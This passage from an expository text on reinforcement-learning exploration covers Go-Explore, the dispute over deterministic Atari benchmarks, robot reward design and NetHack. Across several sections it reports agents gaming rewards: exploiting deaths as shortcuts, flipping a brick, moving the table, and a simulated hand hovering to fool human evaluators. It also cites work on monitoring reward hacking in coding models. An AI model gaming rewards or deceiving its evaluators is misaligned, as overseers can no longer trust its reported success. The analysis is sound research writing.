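| Random network distillation | −3 |
| Average human | 6,464 |
| Go-Explore 2021, image cells | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore 2021, learned return, domain knowledge | 20,093 |
| Expert human | 47,821 |
| Go-Explore 2019, domain knowledge | 59,494 |
| Agent trained on videos of human players | 76,813 |
| Go-Explore 2021, domain knowledge | 102,571 |
| Highest possible for an agent | 112,000 |

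The agent trained on videos had beaten the 2019 version of Go-Explore, but its videos showed people collecting the treasures. Go-Explore found the treasures itself, with help in telling the rooms apart. Without that help, it beats the average human by only 490 points, or by about 2,500 if the human score includes the starting points. Agent57 did better than the image-based version of Go-Explore on four games, including Pitfall, though in an easier test.

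### Dying as a shortcut

After Harry dies, a replacement drops from the trees on the left side of the same room. If he entered from the right and died at once, he has crossed the room without facing the hazards in the middle. Ecoffet and colleagues called this "a form of teleportation" in 2019 and deliberately left it available by letting the agent play on after a death, which they did not do in Montezuma's Revenge. This was also convenient, because Harry always reappears in the same place and the program could not register the jump as a change of room.

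The scoring favours the shortcut because an agent loses 100 points for falling down a hole but none for dying. The archive also favours the shortcut when it saves time, as in Montezuma's Revenge. But Harry's third death ends the game, so an agent can use the shortcut at most twice.

It is debatable whether this is an exploit. Crane knew about the effect. In the manual he advises players to run left, because the logs roll from right to left and because a player who dies will then have fewer deadly hazards to face again. He presents this as a way to lose less from an accident and does not suggest dying on purpose. An agent that does so still collects treasure, the object of the game, so the tactic would be a problem only for someone who also wanted Harry to survive. Ecoffet et al. do not report how often their agents used it.

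## Deterministic emulators, saved states and what counts as a solution

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. An emulated game begins in the same state every time, and in almost every game the same joystick actions produce the same result. An agent can therefore memorise a good sequence of actions and repeat it without using the screen as input. Researchers call this open-loop play, as opposed to closed-loop play, in which the agent responds to what is on the screen.

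The difference between finding a high-scoring list of actions and learning a policy mattered little for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as long as no search could find such a list. Go-Explore found one for each game by searching a deterministic emulator and restoring saved states. Researchers then disagreed about whether it had solved the games or avoided the hard part.

### The Brute

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an agent built to exploit determinism. It stores the games it has played as a tree, in which each point represents a complete history of actions and screens since the start of the game. One try is enough to learn what an action does at that point, because the result never changes. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the best total score it has reached from each point. It then replays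 its best game, with an occasional random action that may lead to a better one.

The Brute learns nothing that carries over from one history to another, so when a familiar screen appears after a different opening, it starts from scratch. Yet in a 2015 comparison under somewhat different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

Neural networks can memorise too. Machado and his co-authors reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who evolved networks to play 61 Atari games. Networks that had evolved to memorise did significantly worse after even mild random disturbances. Networks evolved with some randomness coped better with disturbances but scored lower in the undisturbed games, so a deterministic test would have ranked the more fragile networks higher.

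### Sticky actions and random waiting

Machado and his co-authors proposed sticky actions to tell the two kinds of player apart. If $a_t$ is the action the agent wants at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action the emulator carries out, then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25. \end{cases}$$

The emulator applies this rule at every frame, while the agent typically chooses an action once every four frames. A new action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in 19%. It fails to start before the agent's next choice in only 0.4%. The delay averages a third of a frame, which an agent that watches the screen can usually correct for, but one replaying a memorised list of actions cannot. If the list changes action 20 times, all 20 changes happen on time with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about once in 315 games.

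Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of a 50-million-frame training run.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
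| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN's score never changed by more than 11%. A third agent, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen, lost up to 19%. Sticky actions therefore made some games a little harder even for an agent that did not rely on memorised lists of actions.

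Until then, the usual precaution had been to make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it started to play. This gives at most 31 different openings, and the game is deterministic after each one, so an agent could still memorise a separate list of actions for each. In Freeway the wait makes no difference. Machado and his co-authors found that methods like the Brute still do well with random waits.

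They also considered replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but a single random move can throw the player off the pyramid in Q\*bert. With sticky actions, an agent can let go of the joystick shortly before it reaches the edge, and the old action will very probably stop in time. Another option was to start each test from a random point in a human player's game, but this makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score all 21 points.

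The choice of test also affects which exploits an agent can use. With random waiting, the agent can still perform a perfectly timed sequence that triggers a bug, a risk that Machado and his co-authors mention in Q\*bert. Sticky actions make such a sequence unreliable, but exploits as simple as the treasure room curse remain reliable.

Machado and his co-authors recommended using sticky actions during training as well as testing, and reporting an agent's average score while it was still learning. Otherwise, they noted, an agent could explore throughout training, score badly, and switch to good play only for the test. They considered that an interesting problem, but said that reinforcement learning normally expects an agent to keep improving as it gains experience. A year later, Go-Explore took almost exactly the explore-first approach they had described.

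### Uber's announcement

Uber's AI laboratory announced Go-Explore on 26 November 2018. Lehman and colleagues wrote that it could score over 2,000,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and averaged over 400,000. These figures came from the version with domain knowledge, whose networks averaged 469,209 points and finished 29 levels. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 35,410 points, about three times RND's 11,347.

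Uber's researchers tested the networks only with random waiting, whereas Burda and his colleagues used sticky actions to train and test RND. Critics, including Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, objected that Uber was comparing solutions to two different problems.

Lehman and his co-authors replied on 3 December that random waiting had been the standard since at least 2015 and that they had not known the field was moving away from it. They agreed that sticky actions were a harder test and ran that test on their existing networks. Nine days later they published results for networks that had also trained with sticky actions.

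| Test | Montezuma's Revenge, image cells | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random waiting | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Sticky actions, same networks | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions, after training with them | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The 3 December note appears to swap the figures 19,540 and 72,543. Joost Huizinga, one of Go-Explore's developers, gave 19,540 as the score without domain knowledge, and the table lists it that way.

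The original networks had relied heavily on the game's predictability. Sticky actions cut their score on Montezuma's Revenge by 45% without domain knowledge and by 85% with it. All three averages were still above those of earlier agents, and training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases. The announcement had overstated how well the networks coped with randomness, but its claim to have beaten the previous scores was still true with sticky actions.

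### The argument over saved states

The retests did not address the critics' main objection, which concerned training. An agent that can save and restore the emulator has access to an exact model of the game. It can try an action, see the result and undo it. Programs that play Go also use an exact model, but that model is just the rules, which every player knows. An Atari agent normally has to discover what its actions do, so the critics thought it unfair to compare Go-Explore with agents that could not undo their actions.

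Lehman and colleagues answered that the benchmark could represent two kinds of problem, depending on whether only the trained agent has to cope with randomness or the learning algorithm has to cope with it during training too. They argued that most practical uses belong to the first kind, at least for the foreseeable future, because current algorithms need enormous amounts of experience and take unsafe actions while they learn. Engineers therefore train robots in simulators, which can be made deterministic by fixing the random seed. They accepted that learning directly in the real world is a problem of the second kind, and that RND still held the record on Montezuma's Revenge when training included randomness. They proposed a separate benchmark for each kind.

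Lehman and his co-authors applied the same distinction to other people's work. Uber had said that no algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall without human demonstrations, and readers pointed out two papers that reported such scores. Lehman and his co-authors kept their claim because, as far as they knew, both papers had tested their agents in a fully deterministic game, where Go-Explore's search had passed 60,000 points.

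Some critics called Go-Explore an exhaustive search that anyone could have run with the same access to saved states. Earlier searches give a rough idea of how much that access helped. In 2015 a planning algorithm by Lipovetzky, Ramírez and Geffner scored 540 on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016 a student's search program reached 14,900 with a few rules written for the game, including a penalty for opening certain doors. That score was higher than RND's published average two years later, though the program produced a list of actions rather than a trained player. Saved states plus some knowledge of the game could therefore beat the best novelty-seeking agents. But no earlier search came close to Go-Explore's result without domain knowledge, so the archive must account for much of the gain.

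Lehman and his co-authors also said that a trained network could replace the saved states. Sherjil Ozair, another critic, doubted that this would be practical, because the most useful places to return to are new ones, which the agent has reached perhaps once, and a network usually needs many examples to learn a route. He thought it was up to Uber to prove that it could work. Policy-based Go-Explore, which trained with sticky actions throughout, later showed that it could. Some copies of its agent replayed stored routes so that the network could learn repeatedly from rare successes.

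### Help from human demonstrations

Arthur Juliani, a researcher at the game-software company Unity, had made a similar objection in July 2018, just after DeepMind and OpenAI reported high scores on Montezuma's Revenge for agents that learned from human play. He argued that these agents had not solved the problem that made the game interesting, because they had learned from the demonstrations where the rewards were.

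Salimans and Chen had used both a human demonstration and saved states. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* announced RND a few weeks before Uber's post. It attributed all significant improvement since 2016 to demonstrations or access to the emulator's state, and presented RND as progress without either.

A demonstration shows the agent which way to go, so it hardly needs to explore. A saved state lets the agent try again from a distant place without first having to reach it, but the agent still has to discover what lies beyond. Go-Explore had no demonstrations, so Juliani's objection does not apply to it. A human player gets neither demonstrations nor saved states but, unlike an untrained network, can already recognise a key or a ladder.

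### A lucky way across the highway

Searching a deterministic environment can also produce a solution that is useless anywhere else. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that in a random environment, even an agent that acts perfectly may be unable to repeat a lucky sequence of actions, such as one that crosses a busy highway.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the far side of a road. It can run straight across in 10 steps or use a footbridge, which takes 100 steps but is always safe. Cars come so fast and unpredictably that running across succeeds only 1% of the time, however skilled the agent is.

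In a deterministic simulator, the cars follow the same pattern every time. Go-Explore restores the state at the roadside and tries different movements. If each try has a 1% chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The archive then holds a route across the road, which works on every replay because the same gap always opens at the same moment. If Go-Explore has already found a route over the bridge, it discards the bridge route, since the road route earns the same score in fewer actions.

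Robustification then puts the agent in random traffic. The backward algorithm moves on only once 20% of attempts match the demonstration's score, but from the roadside only 1% can. The agent can look for another route and might try the bridge, but the algorithm stops any attempt that falls more than 50 steps behind the demonstration. The demonstration has its 100 points after 10 steps, so the algorithm would stop an agent on the bridge at about step 60, well before it got across.

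Huizinga suggested running the search several times with different random seeds, so that the demonstrations cover a wider range of situations. That would help in games where some places can be reached only under certain conditions. On the highway, each search would find a different lucky gap, so the demonstrations would differ only in when the agent runs. A better remedy is to measure how often the agent can repeat each route and drop those that mostly fail. Ecoffet and his co-authors point out that policy-based Go-Explore can detect such failures early, because the agent has to travel back through a random environment. It would still need a rule for acting on them, since its archive is also biased toward shorter routes.

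They say lucky sequences were not a major obstacle in their experiments. Atari games with sticky actions are a fairly mild case, because the hazards still move in regular patterns and the randomness affects only the timing of the player's actions. A game such as poker would be much harder, because a search with a fixed deck would learn which hands win instead of how to play them.

### Exploit or tool?

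A memorised list of actions is an exploit if the benchmark is meant to reward good decisions but its scores don't distinguish them from memorisation. The Brute exploited the deterministic Atari benchmark in this way, as it was designed to. The action lists from Go-Explore's exploration phase would also be exploits if researchers reported their scores as the final result.

The networks that Go-Explore trains choose their actions from the screen image rather than replaying a fixed sequence. After training with sticky actions, they keep scoring when the emulator delays their moves. In December 2018, one network learned from a Pitfall demonstration worth 22,505 points and scored 64,616 in its best game.

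The purpose of the score remains in dispute. It measures only how well the finished agent plays, but according to OpenAI, many researchers had come to equate progress on Montezuma's Revenge with progress in exploration. The score was the right measure for researchers who had a simulator and wanted a good player. It was the wrong measure of how well an algorithm explores a world it cannot rewind, because restoring saved states raises the score without improving that ability.

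Determinism is therefore a legitimate tool for tasks with a reliable simulator, provided that the final test includes the randomness the agent will face. The agent in the highway example would cross perfectly in a deterministic test but fail as soon as the traffic was random. Uber was wrong to present its result as a win over agents that had worked without the simulator's help.

Policy-based Go-Explore only partly fixes that comparison. It did not use saved states, but Ecoffet and his co-authors tested it only with domain knowledge, and they tested the version without domain knowledge only with saved states. None of their results on the two games was therefore obtained under the same conditions as RND's scores. In August 2019, nine months after Uber's announcement, Toromanoff and colleagues still described Montezuma's Revenge as unsolved by general algorithms. They wanted agents to train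 and test under the same conditions, which they considered closer to realistic tasks.

### Agent57 under easier rules

DeepMind's Agent57, published in March 2020, was the first agent to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. It trains a family of policies, some mainly seeking novelty and others mainly seeking points, and learns which to use at each stage of training. Its novelty bonus combines RND with a memory of what the agent has already seen in the current game.

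Agent57 used neither saved states nor domain knowledge, but its tests used random waiting instead of sticky actions. It trained on 100 billion frames, which equals about 53 years of continuous play. The table lists its average scores alongside others from 2018 to 2021.

| Agent | Help during the search | Randomness in the search | Randomness in the test | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
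| RND | none | sticky actions | sticky actions | 8,152 | −3 |
| Agent57 | none | random waiting | random waiting | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Go-Explore 2021, image cells | saved states | none | sticky actions | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore 2021, learned return | domain knowledge | sticky actions | sticky actions | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore 2021, domain knowledge | saved states and domain knowledge | none | sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

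On Pitfall, Agent57 scored almost three times as much as Go-Explore with image cells. It came within 7% of policy-based Go-Explore, which had access to the room number but needed only a tenth as many frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored far below every version of Go-Explore and barely above RND.

Ecoffet and colleagues left Agent57 out of their list of previous best scores because it was tested under easier conditions, without sticky actions. It is hard to say how much sticky actions would have lowered its score. They hardly affected DQN in the five games that Machado and his co-authors tried, but an agent that trains for 100 billion frames in a nearly deterministic game has far more opportunity to memorise. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record, but sticky actions were only one of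 three changes. They also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life and gave it all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones.

### Time limits and human records

A game's time limit can affect scores as much as its randomness does. Machado and his co-authors ended each game after five minutes, while most other researchers allowed 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit makes the score about six times as high. Agents that can survive until the end score nearly the same, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of which one plays better.

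Toromanoff and colleagues proposed letting games run for up to 100 hours but stopping any game in which the agent had gone five minutes without a reward. They tested Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, on 58 games for which they could find a human world record. It beat the record on none of them with a five-minute limit, on one with a 30-minute limit and on four with the new rule. The median score rose only from 2.6% to 3.1% of the record, because most of the agents were too weak to benefit from extra time.

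These percentages use the formula

$$100 \times \frac{a - r}{w - r},$$

where $a$ is the agent's score, $r$ is the score of random play and $w$ is the world record. Earlier studies put the score of a single human tester in place of $w$. On that older scale, the world records themselves have a median of about 4,400%, while Rainbow's median was around 200%. An agent could thus be called superhuman, on average, while playing far worse than the best people.

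Scores on Montezuma's Revenge look very different depending on the baseline. Random play scores close to zero, and the world record is 1,219,200. Go-Explore with image cells scored 43,791 points, which is 921% of the average human score but 3.6% of the record. Agent57 scored 9,352 points, about twice the average human score and 0.8% of the record.

Only the version with saved states and domain knowledge beats the human record, scoring 142% of it, and that result depends on how long games could last. The limit was 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes. If the agent scores at a steady rate, it would have about 468,000 points after 30 minutes (38% of the record) and 78,000 after five (6%). People set their records over several hours of play, so a short limit would have kept the same agent below the human record.

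## A robot arm rewarded only for success

Atari games come with a score, but designers have to write a robot's reward themselves and can easily make mistakes. Ecoffet and colleagues expected better exploration to make reward design safer, because designers could reward only the result, without the hand-made dense rewards that often lead to reward hacking.

### The shelf task

Ecoffet and colleagues tried this on a simulated Fetch robot, which had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The agent controlled all nine joints of the arm independently and acted 12.5 times per second. The arm could move as freely as the real robot's specifications allow, whereas researchers often restrict an arm to positions that make grasping more likely. The agent received a reward only when the object was on the target shelf.

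PPO, a standard learning algorithm, never received a reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each. A frame here is one action, so each run equals about two and a half years of robot time. A second version of PPO received a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for entering a cell it had visited $n$ times, which favored rarely visited cells. It also never received the task's reward, in 40 runs of two billion frames each.

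Go-Explore repeatedly restored a saved state and tried 30 random actions from it. It found a solution in all 200 exploration runs, 50 for each shelf. Each run lasted 20 million frames, or about 18 days of robot time.

The cells contained a lot of domain knowledge from the simulator. They recorded the rough position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, for shelves with doors, the positions of the door and latch. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the designers built their ideas of progress into the search instead of the reward. A cell for grasping helps Go-Explore continue from states where the arm holds the object, but a finished policy gets no reward for holding it.

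The PPO agents with the bonus used the same cells but failed at the task. In the 20 runs analysed, every agent touched the object and at some point closed both fingers around it. In 18 of those runs, the agent grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though reaching the rarer state earned a larger bonus. Of the other two agents, one never lifted the object and the other lifted it less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. Ecoffet and colleagues see this as evidence of derailment, with random actions disrupting the grasp. The counts fit that explanation, but they could also result from the network being slow to learn from rare successes.

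The researchers then used robustification to train 200 networks, and 198 of them succeeded in more than 98.5% of attempts. The other two had not reached that level after three billion frames. The experiment shows that good search can make a simple reward usable. The researchers did not train an agent on a dense reward, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often one would have gone wrong on the same task.

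### What the reward left out

Besides being rewarded for success, the agent lost 1 point if it took the object back out of the shelf. During robustification, it also had to continue for a random number of steps after succeeding, up to 54, so that it would learn to leave the object there. These extra steps lasted at most 4.3 seconds, and about half the time they lasted less than 0.6 seconds.

The reward also did not depend on how the object reached the shelf. Go-Explore found some action sequences that throw the object onto the shelf and others that put it down gently. The search may have favoured throwing, because the archive keeps the shorter of two sequences with equal scores. The researchers also continued the search after its first success to find shorter solutions, which are easier to robustify.

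A throw that is harmless in a simulator could break a real cup. Robustification may have removed throws that were hard to repeat, but Ecoffet and colleagues do not report how the finished networks placed the object.

### The flipped brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known case of a faulty intermediate reward. A simulated arm, which also had nine joints, had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. It learned nothing from a reward for stacked bricks alone, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages. The agent could collect the rewards at each of the 150 steps in an episode.

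| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers towards the brick | up to 0.125 |
| Lifting the brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Moving the held brick towards the other one | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking the bricks | 1 |

With the full set of rewards, the arm learned to stack. But earlier reward designs failed in unexpected ways. One agent learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. Another would not stack the brick, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. A third flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping was enough to earn it.

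The agent exploited the reward by flipping the brick, but this does not prove that the whole reward was misspecified. In the final version, the intermediate stages give at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over an episode, while an arm that stacks the brick within the first 50 steps receives at least 100. If the agent that flipped the brick could also receive the stacking reward at these rates, stacking was still the best policy. In that case, the reward was deceptive, and an agent that explored better would have learned to stack the brick instead of flipping it.

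*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a different account, in which the agent received a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. If both bricks are the same size, flipping one raises its bottom face at least as high as stacking it does. Flipping is also easier, so better exploration would not have helped.

The case is also weaker evidence against dense rewards than it first appears, because the grasping reward was a yes-or-no test of whether the arm had lifted the brick. Popov and colleagues used the same kind of test as the only reward when they trained the arm just to grasp, so measuring the wrong point would have spoiled that success-only reward too.

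Popov and colleagues also taught the arm to stack using only the reward for stacking. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that had already learned the task, much as Salimans and Chen later did with a human demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. The arm learned within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. This supports the argument for success-only rewards, although the method requires a controller that already works. Go-Explore removes that requirement by finding its own solutions.

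Some newer dense rewards come from models that estimate a robot's progress from images. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that poor estimates can lead a robot to states that look right but fail. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned a dense reward from videos of experts. They added a detector for unfamiliar situations and a module that regulates grasping, partly to prevent reward hacking. With these safeguards, their reward matched or beat handcrafted ones on several difficult tasks.

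### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of it never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

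$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero after an episode ends, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends only on where the agent started, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

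In version A of the corridor, an agent has five steps to reach a door worth 100 points. Let $\phi$ be minus the distance to the door, with no discounting. Each step to the right then earns 1 point immediately. An agent that takes three steps right and then stands still collects 3 points, plus another 2 at the end, when the potential changes from −2 to 0. An agent that walks left for all five steps loses 5 points and gets 10 back at the end. Every route earns 5 extra points, so a route that opens the door scores 105 and any other route scores 5. Because all policies keep their order, the original and shaped rewards are not a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

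Shaping that lacks this form can reward an agent for going in circles. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal. If each lap includes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres away from it, a reward of 1 point per metre of progress gives the agent 10 points every lap. With a potential and no discounting, the agent would lose those 10 points on the way back. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not come from a potential.

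Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, though some may be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that leave the best policies of a given task unchanged.

The penalty in the shelf task follows the same principle. If the agent earns 1 point for success, it loses that point when it takes the object out, so it cannot gain points by repeatedly removing and replacing the object. Popov and colleagues' rewards did not follow this principle, because their arm could earn points at every step by holding the brick. With a potential, the arm would have earned the points once, when it lifted the brick, and lost them if it dropped the brick.

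The theorem weakens the argument that avoiding hackable rewards requires better exploration, because designers can give frequent feedback without changing the best policy. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) does this on real robots, adding a potential to a success-only reward to avoid reward hacking. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a network to tell successful attempts from failed ones, then rewards the robot for behaving as it did in the successful ones. The paper proves that this does not change the best policy, and its robots learned faster than with the sparse reward alone. But the method needs some successes to learn from, so it cannot replace exploration on a task like the four shelves.

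A distance-based potential can still lead the search into a dead end, as in the coffee-machine example. It also preserves any fault in the original reward, including a poor definition of success.

### The right result by the wrong route

FetchPush, a simulated task for the same model of robot, shows how a reward for success can produce the wrong behavior. The arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. According to Farama, the default reward depends only on whether the block is within 5 cm of the target. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported that an arm had learned to move the table instead. That agent was probably rewarded only for success, because it was trained with hindsight experience replay, a method designed for such rewards.

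A dense reward would not have prevented this. FetchPush has an optional dense reward equal to the negative of the distance between the block and the target, and moving the table improves it just as well. Both rewards depend only on where the block is, not how it got there. The remedy here, with either reward, is to fix the table in place or penalise moving it.

A direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards in a coding task points the same way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) rewarded models either for passing all the tests (sparse) or in proportion to the number passed (dense). Reward hacking took hold slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. This finding may not apply to robots, because both rewards here came from the same tests, while a robot's dense reward often measures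 something other than the final outcome.

It can also be unclear whether an unexpected route is a fault. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one task the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping, carrying and putting down the can, but after reinforcement learning it pushed the can into place.

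Li and colleagues welcomed this as a more efficient solution. They credited the sparse reward, which was the same for pushing as for grasping. This left the robot free to find a new method. An agent that moves the table has the same freedom. If the can were open and full, its owner might prefer the demonstrated method, but the reward would not reflect that.

Outside a simulator, a person or a model also has to judge whether the robot succeeded, and if the judge mistakes some failures for successes, the robot can learn to produce those failures. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that fooled human evaluators by hovering between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge videos of a robot's attempts. The model accepted too many failures when asked for a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers counted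 an attempt as a success only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives.

### Success-only rewards since 2025

Success-only rewards have become common in robotics, but often without better exploration. Many researchers instead start from a model that has learned from demonstrations and already succeeds some of the time. Li and colleagues tested how much this starting point matters on five simulated tasks.

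| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the model never succeeded, so every attempt earned zero reward and it had nothing to learn from. PPO had failed on the four shelves for the same reason. A few demonstrations can be enough if the model then succeeds occasionally. On a set of longer tasks from another benchmark, the model succeeded 17.3% of the time after training on one demonstration per task, and reinforcement learning raised that to 91.7%.

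Other researchers are still working on the search itself, which remains very difficult for standard algorithms when rewards are sparse. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports a method that succeeds in 87.67% of attempts at a task called Unlock, where the standard algorithms PPO and SAC never succeed. In a ping-pong task for a robot arm, the method succeeds 35.78% of the time, compared with 6.70% for SAC and zero for PPO.

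Designers also keep adding to the reward for success. *PolicyTrim* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no reward is the same for slow and fast successes, and adds a reward for saving steps. *π\*0.6* (2025) subtracts 1 point for every step until the robot succeeds and a large amount if it fails. This formula suits almost any task, but it would favour throwing an object onto a shelf if that took fewer steps than placing it carefully.

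*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) comes close to rewarding only the result, but also adds small penalties for joint speed and rapid changes of action and, in one task, a reward for moving the arm back towards its starting position. It uses simple tests of success, such as whether a bottle has reached a height of at least 25 cm or a lightbulb has turned through more than a full circle.

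The paper uses the same tests to train and evaluate the robot, so if the robot found a way to raise the bottle without a proper grip, both its reward and its reported success rate would go up. *SOLE-R1* (2026) keeps its evaluation separate from training, but counts an attempt as successful if the robot meets the condition at any moment, even if it lifts the object and immediately drops it. The extra steps in the shelf task were meant to catch that kind of failure.

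## NetHack and the search for the Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that displays its world as letters and symbols. To win, the player has to go down more than 50 levels, take an amulet from the bottom, carry it back up and through five more levels, and offer it to a god. Players call this an ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game starts at the top of a different dungeon.

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned NetHack into a reinforcement learning benchmark in *The NetHack Learning Environment* because they wanted a test that agents could not pass by memorising. The game generates new levels from a random seed each time, so an agent almost never meets the same situation twice, and a route from one game is of little use in the next. They argued that this rules out Go-Explore, which depends on returning to places it has already visited. They also doubted that Go-Explore's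 method of grouping states into cells using small images would work well for NetHack, because its states are made up of hundreds of possible symbols.

In NetHack experiments, agents that trained on a few dungeons did well in those but poorly in 100 new ones. The gap was narrow only for agents that trained on at least 1,000 dungeons, which shows how much variety it takes to prevent memorisation.

### A reward five levels down

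One of the benchmark's tasks is to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent receives 1,000 points for reaching her and nothing for getting closer, so the reward is sparse. The agent usually has to find several staircases and search whole levels, including side branches of the dungeon.

Küttler and his co-authors trained a standard agent on this task with four different characters, using five runs of a billion steps for each character. They also trained agents on the game score, which rises when a player kills monsters or goes deeper into the dungeon.

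| Character | Average level, trained on score | Average level, trained on the Oracle task | Oracle found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Valkyrie | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.02% |
| Wizard | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Tourist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0% |

The 0.02% success rate is one lucky game out of 5,000. An agent playing a monk hardly left the first level when it was rewarded only for meeting the Oracle, although one trained on the game score often went deep enough to meet her.

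Adding an RND novelty bonus did not help agents find the Oracle, although it raised the valkyrie's success at finding the first staircase from 75% to 91%. Küttler and his co-authors suggest that novelty is a poor guide in NetHack because an agent constantly enters new states. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on the RND bonus alone made no significant progress even when the dungeon stayed the same.

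The program that checks for success reads the game's display and marks the task complete if a character beside the player appears to be the Oracle. This works in ordinary play because the display is accurate.

### Motif: a reward from a language model

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to give an agent common sense about what counts as progress. A person who finds a key knows it may open a door, whereas an untrained agent has to discover this. Motif takes such knowledge from a language model and turns it into an intrinsic reward. The language model's only role is to compare short messages, such as "You kill the newt!", which NetHack shows on 10% to 20% of screens.

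In the first of the method's three steps, the researchers collected about ten million screens from agents trained on the game score and drew 500,000 pairs from them. They gave the messages in each pair to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was better, if either. In their standard prompt, they told the model to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down.

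Second, they trained a small neural network, the reward model, to give each message a number $r_\phi$ that fits these answers. The reward model's probability of preferring screen $o_1$ to screen $o_2$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}.$$

The loss for a pair depends on the language model's answer, and training minimises its average over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if it chose } o_1, \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it chose } o_2, \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(p(1-p)\big) & \text{if it chose neither.} \end{cases}$$

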